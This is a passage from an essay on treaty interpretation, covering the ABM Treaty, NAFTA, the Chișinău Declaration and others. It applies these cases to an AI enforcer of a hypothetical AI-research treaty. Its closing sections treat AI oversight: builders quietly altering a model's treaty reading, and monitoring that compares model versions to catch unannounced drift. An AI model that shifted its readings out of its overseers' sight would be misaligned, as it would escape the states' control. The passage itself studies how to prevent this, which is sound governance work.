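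An enforcer that followed state practice would have reached the same answer more easily. Both states had kept to the narrow interpretation for thirteen years, and the US government had stated it in reports to Congress every year from 1979. The Soviet Union rejected the new reading at once, so the parties had not reached the agreement that the legal test for later practice requires. A looser system that gave extra weight to the newest official statements might have adopted the new reading within a day.

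The dispute also supports Nitze's more practical warning. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union defended the radar with a narrow reading of one sentence, which exempted radars for tracking objects in space. Nitze pointed out that the American accusation depended on reading the treaty as a whole, so the United States could lose its case against the radar if it began isolating sentences to permit its own lasers. Even without a court, states have some reason to be careful with a method of interpretation that will also be applied to them.

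The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reported that, after protests from NATO allies, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would follow the narrow interpretation of the treaty in practice but still maintained that the broad one was justified. In 1987 Congress blocked tests that went beyond the narrow interpretation. Yet an internal paper published by the State Department shows that some officials wanted a reading "broader than the broad interpretation".

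The treaty hardly needed an evolving meaning to keep lasers from becoming a loophole, because its negotiators had defined a missile defense by its function. But it lacked a way to tell when a new device had become capable enough to count. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, in 1987 Nitze and the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov listed the new technologies, such as lasers, particle beams and kinetic energy, and considered a capability threshold for each. The treaty already used such a threshold for radars, based on power multiplied by antenna area. The parties have to negotiate these numbers, because no reading of the word "component" could produce them.

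The two sides later negotiated thresholds for a different problem, how to tell permitted defenses against shorter-range missiles from banned defenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that interceptors slower than 3 kilometers per second would be exempt from the treaty's limits if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometers per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometers. For faster interceptors, each country would still judge its own compliance.

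Those agreements never took effect, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The Heritage Foundation's *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* had blamed the lack of regular renegotiation for making the treaty outdated and proposed that it expire in 1999. The parties reviewed the treaty every five years but were not obliged to change anything. The withdrawal is the strongest evidence in the dispute for letting meanings move, since fixing the words did not save the treaty. But the broad interpretation would hardly have saved it either. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, complained that it would gut the treaty.

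### An illustration of the costs

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. The numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

If a term's meaning is fixed, the expected harm for each year of the treaty is the chance that the term becomes outdated that year, multiplied by the years needed to amend it and by the harm it does per year. If the meaning tracks practice, the same calculation uses the chance of a wrong change, the years needed to reverse it, and the harm that change does per year.

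| Rule | Yearly chance of a problem | Years to correct it | Yearly harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Tracking, slow reversal | 0.02 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Tracking, fast reversal | 0.02 | 1 | 20 | 0.4 |

In this example, wrong changes are rarer than outdated terms but much more harmful. Tracking does twice as much harm as fixing the meaning if states need five years to reverse an error, and less than half as much if they need one year. The two rules do equal harm at two and a half years.

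Five years may be optimistic, since the US government adopted the broad interpretation in 1985 and did not formally abandon it until 1993, under a new president. In the meantime, Congress and the allies contained the damage by keeping the government to the narrow interpretation in practice. An enforcer that acted immediately on each new reading would not have given them time to do so.

A machine could also make fixing the meaning more harmful. The yearly harm of 1 depends on people ignoring the silliest results of an outdated term. If a machine applied the term strictly and that harm rose to 3, tracking would do less harm than fixing, even with slow reversal.

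The calculation simplifies by assuming that a fixed enforcer never misreads the original meaning and that a tracking enforcer catches every outdated term. It also adds up harm to different states, so a rule could produce little total harm while one state suffered nearly all of it. The calculation does not work at all for irreversible errors. If a mistaken reading allowed a state to build a dangerous AI system, going back to the old reading a year later might not help.

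### Which treaties suit which rule

A fixed meaning suits boundary treaties. The words that define a border seldom become harmful with age, but a border that moved as the usage of those words changed could start a conflict. If a river border no longer makes sense, the neighbors can negotiate a new one, although the dispute over the Danube dams shows that this can take a very long time.

Arms limits also suit a fixed meaning, but for a different reason. Although their terms become outdated, sometimes quickly, each party gains from loosening the limits on itself, and the strongest party has the best chance of getting away with it. Negotiators should define weapons by function, as they did in 1972, and set dates for revising the technical thresholds. In 1987 the FAS, an association of American scientists, argued similarly for periodically updating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Mayer is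 right that an interpreter should not read the sentences of such a treaty in isolation, but one can read them in light of its purpose without letting that purpose evolve.

Human rights treaties are the best candidates for a meaning that evolves. The people they protect are not parties and cannot negotiate an amendment, and their governments may not want to. Koremenos considers human rights much less exposed to sudden shocks than commodity trade, so end dates are less useful in these treaties. States protect themselves with reservations instead. In Koremenos's sample, 32% of human rights agreements had reservations attached when they entered into force, compared with 1% of economic agreements. An AI enforcer could adopt changes in meaning that increase a person's protection and keep the older meaning when a change would reduce it. This would not settle every case, because one person's right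 can limit another's.

Technical standards need to change often, and letting them change is less dangerous. States may argue about which standard to adopt, but Koremenos points out that they have little incentive to break it once they have chosen. A country gains nothing by using a radio frequency that nobody else can receive. Gradual tracking would be a poor method even here, because everyone needs to change together. If half the states' agents adopted a new data format in March and the rest in June, their systems could not communicate in between. A committee should publish each new version with a date for all the agents to switch.

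Many treaties contain clauses of several types, so the parties may need more than one rule. In the treaty on AI research, the method for counting operations is a technical standard, which the states could update on fixed dates. The limit of 10^26 is an arms limit, and should change only by agreement or on a schedule in the treaty. The enforcer should also treat "meaningful human supervision" as an arms limit, although it resembles the vague language of a human rights treaty, because the states owe this duty to one another and those with the most laboratories gain the most from relaxing it. If the standard at signing was prior approval, the enforcer should require prior approval until all twenty states agree on something else.

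## Who should decide that a meaning has changed?

If an enforcer must require prior approval of experiments until all twenty states agree on something else, someone must be able to declare that they have agreed. The states could do this jointly, let a meeting of the parties vote, or leave it to a court or arbitral body. The people who build and update the AI could also change the meaning in practice, without any legal authority and perhaps without noticing.

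### When all the parties agree

Governments can quickly settle a treaty's meaning together, as the parties to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) did in 2001. NAFTA's investment chapter let foreign investors bring claims against Canada, Mexico or the United States before arbitrators, and Article 1105 promised them "fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001, in a claim by the American timber company Pope & Talbot, a tribunal held that Canada owed investors this treatment in addition to the minimum standard that customary international law guarantees to foreigners. On July 31 the three governments, acting through the Free Trade Commission, issued a note declaring that the phrase required nothing beyond that minimum. Under NAFTA, the commission's interpretations were binding on tribunals.

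The governments issued the note in less than four months, before the tribunal had decided how much Canada owed, so Canada had helped to restate the rule while it was the defendant in the case. In their 2002 award on damages, the arbitrators wrote that if they had to choose, they would call the note an amendment rather than an interpretation. They avoided choosing by finding that Canada had also failed to meet the lower standard.

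Later tribunals were more willing to accept the note. In *ADF v. United States* (2003), the arbitrators saw no better authority on what the parties meant than the parties themselves. The tribunal in *Mondev v. United States* (2002) also applied the note, but held that the customary minimum standard had developed since the classic cases of the 1920s. The governments had tied the clause to a standard that changes, so the meaning of fair treatment could still change after their note.

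James Crawford, one of the *Mondev* arbitrators, later wrote that "the parties to a treaty own the treaty and can interpret it", and that others might not question how reasonably they do so. *Are Joint Interpretive Agreements Conclusive?* (Zarbiyev, 2024) quotes this view and finds that lawyers long took it for granted without much law to support it. The Vienna Convention only requires an interpreter to take a later agreement into account. Zarbiyev thinks the parties had this authority in practice because most treaties were bargains between two states, and nobody else was in a position to offer a rival reading. Since then, international courts and campaign groups have become credible interpreters, and many treaties give rights to individuals or investors.

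In 2011 the International Law Commission wrote that an interpretation agreed by the parties prevails and takes on the nature of a treaty. In 2018 it concluded that joint interpretations "are not necessarily legally binding". Zarbiyev criticizes the commission for ignoring this reversal and for leaving out a 1923 advisory opinion that lawyers usually cite for the older view.

Crawford's idea of ownership fits some treaties better than others. In the imagined treaty on AI research, the states owe their duties to one another. If all twenty record that a morning summary counts as supervision, no investor or prisoner loses a right under the treaty. But people outside the negotiations would bear the risk of badly supervised research, and all twenty governments might want to relax the rule at the same time. An enforcer should therefore accept a joint reading if the treaty's wording allows it, and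 otherwise insist on an amendment so that legislatures have a say.

### The Chișinău Declaration

In 2026 a much larger group of governments tried to influence how judges read a treaty, but they had no clause like NAFTA's to make the judges comply. The campaign began in May 2025, when the leaders of nine European states, led by Italy and Denmark, published a letter about the European Court of Human Rights. According to Gauci's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration*, they argued that the court had extended the convention beyond its original intentions in migration cases and was protecting the "wrong people".

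*The Chișinău Political Declaration*, an article by the barrister David Blundell in Solicitors Journal, describes what followed. The Council of Europe's Secretary General responded within days, stressing judicial independence. On December 10, all 46 member states agreed to draft a declaration, and 27 of them signed a separate, tougher statement the same day. On May 15, 2026, ministers and other representatives of all 46 states adopted the Chișinău Declaration by consensus in Moldova's capital.

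The full text, reproduced in EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation in immigration and asylum*, has 58 paragraphs, 32 of which concern migration. The governments wrote that the convention is a living instrument, which keeps it applicable to "novel challenges". They said some migration problems were unforeseen when the convention was drafted or have changed greatly since. Their main example was "instrumentalisation", in which a hostile state pushes migrants across a border to put pressure on its neighbor. They wrote that context matters when a court judges a state's response, and that the migrants' conduct may matter too.

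The governments affirmed that Article 3's ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute. But they added that the threshold for such treatment must "remain high and constant", and that poor healthcare in the receiving country should prevent a deportation only in very exceptional circumstances. On Article 8, which protects private and family life, they emphasized that national authorities should do most of the balancing between a migrant's rights and public safety. They also endorsed pursuing "new approaches", such as "return hubs" in other countries for people a state wants to remove, as long as states meet their obligations under the convention.

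The same document affirms the court's independence, its authority to interpret the convention, and each state's unconditional duty to obey final judgments in cases to which it is a party. The governments asked the court for guidance on instrumentalisation.

This was an unusual use of the living instrument doctrine. The court had invoked present-day conditions in the Tyrer case to find that birching a boy was degrading, whereas governments in Chișinău invoked them to support border controls and asked for the threshold of degrading treatment to stay where it was. Thym (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, calls this "reversed dynamism" and argues that it may be legitimate, because the court's evolving case law has always contained some limits on migrants' rights. This is fair, since the doctrine cannot consistently allow change in only one direction. But the usual reason for letting the convention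 evolve is that the people it protects cannot negotiate an amendment, and that reason does not apply to governments, which can negotiate one.

The declaration met some of the requirements for a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention. The 46 states are all the parties to the human rights convention, and an agreement on meaning need not be binding or take any particular form. Blundell nevertheless denies that the declaration works as an Article 31 instrument, partly because the court had no role in drafting it. That reason is weak, since Article 31(3)(a) requires an agreement between the parties, and the court is not a party.

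The text's content is a better reason for doubt. According to Thym, the committee that prepared it took the restrictive passages from the court's own judgments, and the result gives judges no definite guidance. On the most disputed subject, the governments asked a question but did not agree on an answer.

Governments also described the Chișinău Declaration in incompatible ways. The British government announced an "updated interpretation" of Articles 3 and 8. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Minutes* (2026), the Moldovan chair told the meeting that the declaration "confirms" that the convention provides a clear framework. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, presented it as a "green light to easier deportations" and as recognition that return hubs are legitimate. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Chișinău Declaration Between State Sovereignty and the protection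 of human rights* objects that the paragraph on return hubs only notes that several states have considered them and follows a paragraph requiring compliance with the convention.

If the parties disagree about whether a text changed anything, it is hard to show that they agreed on a new meaning. A few paragraphs, such as the one on the "high and constant" threshold, might still count as an agreement, but they mostly commit the states to positions the court had already taken. Thym thinks that a deeper reversal might require a protocol, which is a formal addition to the convention. After a 2012 declaration in Brighton, states used Protocol No. 15 to add two principles that favor national decision-making to the convention's preamble. It entered into force only in 2021 because every party had to ratify it.

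The declaration could still influence the court even if it isn't a subsequent agreement. Gauci reports from a panel of experts that earlier declarations dealt with procedure, whereas this one addressed the substance of rights while relevant cases were pending. The panel described the drafting as rushed and mostly closed to outsiders. As under NAFTA, the governments are also the defendants in these cases.

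The declaration encourages states to intervene in one another's cases, which can be effective. Blundell recalls that the court's judgment in *M.N. and Others v. Belgium* (2020) reflected a joint submission by four governments almost word for word. According to the Council of Europe's *Volume of Decisions* (2026), the ministers also welcomed an extra yearly meeting with the court's president about developments in the case law. Interventions are a legitimate way to argue about meaning, and the declaration invites other interested groups to use them too. Private meetings between judges and the governments they judge deserve more suspicion.

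Thym wrote in June 2026 that three Grand Chamber cases on instrumentalisation were pending, and that the first judgment might show whether the court would follow the governments. An AI enforcer that treated ministers' announcements as evidence would not have waited for that judgment. It could have changed its reading of two articles on May 14, when the British press release came out, a day before the governments adopted anything.

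### What a divided vote can establish

A meeting of the parties can act despite an objection if the treaty allows decisions by vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons but permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theater by pumping in an aerosol related to the opioid fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. States disagreed about whether the law enforcement exception could cover such chemicals, which act on the central nervous system.

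On December 1, 2021, the annual conference of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted an understanding that using chemicals that act on the central nervous system as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against. When consensus fails, the convention requires two-thirds of the states that vote for or against, so 85 out of 95 was easily enough.

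The vote of 85 to 10 was not enough to prove that the parties agreed. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a conference's decision can embody a subsequent agreement only if it expresses agreement in substance between the parties, whatever procedure they used to adopt it. The ten votes against ruled that out, as Japan's opposition did for the whaling resolutions. The 85 supporters also made up only 44% of the parties.

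The vote still had some legal value. It put 85 governments on record, so they would find it hard to defend such a use by their own police. As the position of a large group of parties, it can be supplementary evidence of what the convention means. It also gave the other 108 parties notice of the reading, so their future silence may carry more weight.

The vote alone would not entitle a shared AI enforcer to apply the 2021 understanding to the ten opponents. Each of the 85 supporters could instruct its own treaty-following agents to apply it, but agents of different states would then refuse different things under the same treaty sentence.

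### Changing the text without waiting for everyone

States can avoid requiring unanimity by agreeing in advance to a faster way of changing the text. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a decision called an adjustment. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the parties meet to consider it. If they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided they include a majority of the voting developing countries and a majority of the other voting countries. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification.

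The original protocol would have halved the industrialized countries' use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. To cover a new chemical, the parties still need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (1974), a committee of the International Maritime Organization can adopt a technical amendment by a two-thirds vote. Governments then have a fixed period to object, usually one or two years. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force for every government that did not object. The previous convention, from 1960, required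 two-thirds of the governments to accept each amendment expressly, which was very slow.

These are modifications, not interpretations. States that can change a rule quickly and openly have less reason to disguise the change as a reading of the old one. The limit of 10^26 operations would suit an adjustment procedure. The twenty states could let two-thirds of the parties lower it, provided that these include a majority of the states with large AI laboratories and a majority of those without. They should not allow opt-outs from that limit, because the states closest to building a dangerous system would have the most reason to use them. Opt-outs from a rule on how laboratories format their records would do less harm.

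The voting rule also determines who can block a change. A threshold based on tonnage gives great weight to countries with large ship registers, such as Panama and Liberia. A threshold based on computing power would do the same for the two or three leading AI states.

### An arbitral body and its own drift

When parties disagree about an existing term, someone needs to decide what it already means. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that the treaty create a court, tribunal or arbitral body to do this, as states did for the law of the sea. Agents would follow its rulings and might eventually extrapolate from them to new cases. The paper argues that this would base the agents' readings on the judgment of a legitimate human interpreter and make radically unorthodox conclusions less likely. The tribunal could also change its mind, so agents would not be stuck with one understanding of an old text.

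The paper warns, however, that the tribunal may itself cause drift. If its rulings move too far from what the states intended or now intend, the agents' behavior will change with them, and states may withdraw from the treaty. The World Trade Organization shows how this can happen. Under its founding agreement, only the member states can adopt authoritative interpretations, but the panels and the Appellate Body came to do most of the interpreting. The member states never used this power to correct a ruling. The United States, which accused the Appellate Body of overreach, instead blocked new appointments to it, and since December 2019 it has had too few members to hear an appeal.

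AI agents would make a tribunal's mistakes more serious. After a doubtful ruling, lawyers in the next dispute can argue that their facts are different, but agents that extrapolate from the ruling could apply it to thousands of experiments within a day. Agents should therefore follow a ruling only when the facts are close to those the tribunal considered, and refer other cases back to the tribunal.

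The parties also need a way to correct the tribunal without destroying it. They could issue joint interpretations of the treaty, as NAFTA allowed, but these should apply only to future conduct so that no government could use one to escape a pending case. The parties would still have to prevent a state from disabling the tribunal by boycotting appointments, perhaps by letting judges stay until their successors take office.

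A tribunal can also be slow. The International Court of Justice took two and a half years to answer the question about the right to strike. A standing panel that interprets only one treaty should be faster. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that such a panel would be harder to fit into an older treaty, where existing interpreters may resist losing power.

### Whoever updates the model

The builder can change the AI's reading of a treaty within hours by editing an instruction, retraining the model or replacing it, though no treaty rule gives the builder this authority. The builder's home government, customers or employees might want a particular result, and a small change to an instruction's wording is much easier to hide than a vote. The reading can also change without anyone intending it, because two versions of a model can judge the same material very differently.

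*Treaty-Following AI* examines how a treaty could keep agents aligned with it as developers release new versions, and suggests certified models that are locked against changes. Locking a model would prevent undisclosed edits, but someone must be able to unlock it to fix a security flaw, and the fix could also change how the model interprets the treaty.

| Who decides | Authority | Speed | Main exposure to capture |
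|---|---|---|---|
| All parties jointly | Strongest, if the words can bear the reading | Under four months for NAFTA's three governments, but often much slower | Governments may all gain at the expense of outsiders |
| A meeting that votes | Whatever the treaty gives it, but a divided vote does not prove agreement | Usually the next scheduled meeting | Voting blocs and weighted thresholds |
| A court or arbitral body | Can bind the parties if the treaty provides for it | Months or years | Appointments and pressure from governments that are defendants |
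| The AI's builder | None | Hours | Owners, home government and anyone who can alter the model |

All the parties together should decide whether a core duty has acquired a new meaning. A meeting can adjust numbers and technical rules within limits set by the treaty, and a tribunal can settle disputes about what a term already means. The AI's builder should only carry out others' decisions.

### A procedure for changing a reading

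The procedure proposed below borrows from these treaties. It assumes that the twenty states write it into their treaty and pay for a small technical office independent of the builder.

1. The office keeps a public log of every reading in force. Each entry gives the date, the treaty text, the evidence for the reading, the body that authorized it and the version of the model that applies it.
2. When a party proposes a new reading, the office reruns past cases under the old and new readings. It publishes how many results change, and for which states.
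3. The office sends the proposal and these results to every government, and each government confirms that it has received them.
4. Governments have six months to object. One objection is enough to stop the proposal, because it shows that the parties do not agree.
5. If nobody objects, the new reading applies from a published date, and only to conduct after that date.
6. The office keeps the old reading ready for use. During the first year, any five states can suspend the new one for up to six months while the tribunal reviews it.

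The rerun comes before the notice so that governments know the effects of a reading before they decide. Suppose the fourteen states propose that a morning summary counts as supervision. The office reruns 100,000 past decisions under this reading and finds that 9,000 refusals would have become permissions, 8,000 of them in the two states with the most laboratories. The other governments would then know who gains. The office should also rerun the same cases under the old reading, so that governments do not mistake the model's ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the proposal.

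In this procedure, silence counts as acceptance only because the states agreed to that rule in advance and each confirmed receiving the proposal. Such silence is much better evidence of acceptance than Saint Lucia's failure to object to a labor committee's reports. A single state could still block a sensible reading to extract a concession. The other nineteen could then ask the tribunal whether the treaty already has the meaning they propose, or use the amendment procedure if it does not.

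A tribunal ruling would skip the objection period, since a losing state could otherwise veto it. The office would still log the ruling, rerun past cases and give notice before the agents applied it more widely. If the tribunal found that the old reading had been wrong from the start, it should say so, and a state that had been penalized under that reading could ask to reopen its case. In all other cases, a published starting date would spare states the uncertainty of the European case law, which never identified the day conscientious objection became a right.

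The office could revert to the old reading in a few minutes, but deciding whether to do so could take months. For the research treaty, the stricter of the two readings should apply in the meantime, because a mistaken refusal delays an experiment, while a mistaken permission may be impossible to undo.

### When an update changes a reading by accident

A model update that changes how the enforcer reads a term should go through the same procedure, even if the engineers didn't intend the change. Before the new version makes real decisions, the office should run both versions on past cases and on test cases the builder has never seen, and compare the results term by term.

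If the two versions differ no more than the old version differs from itself on repeated runs, the office can log the update, notify the governments and let it proceed. If they differ more, either the builder must correct the new version until it reproduces the authorized readings, or a party must propose the new reading openly and wait out the objection period. Someone other than the builder has to decide which version reads the treaty correctly, because the comparison shows only that they differ.

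Urgent repairs need an exception, because the parties cannot wait six months to replace a version with a security flaw that an attacker could use. The office could install the repaired version at once but send cases involving any affected term to human officials until the comparison is complete. After every update, the office should also run a fixed set of cases each day to catch unannounced changes. It should keep running new cases through both versions for several months, with only the authorized readings taking effect, to catch disagreements that the old cases could not reveal.
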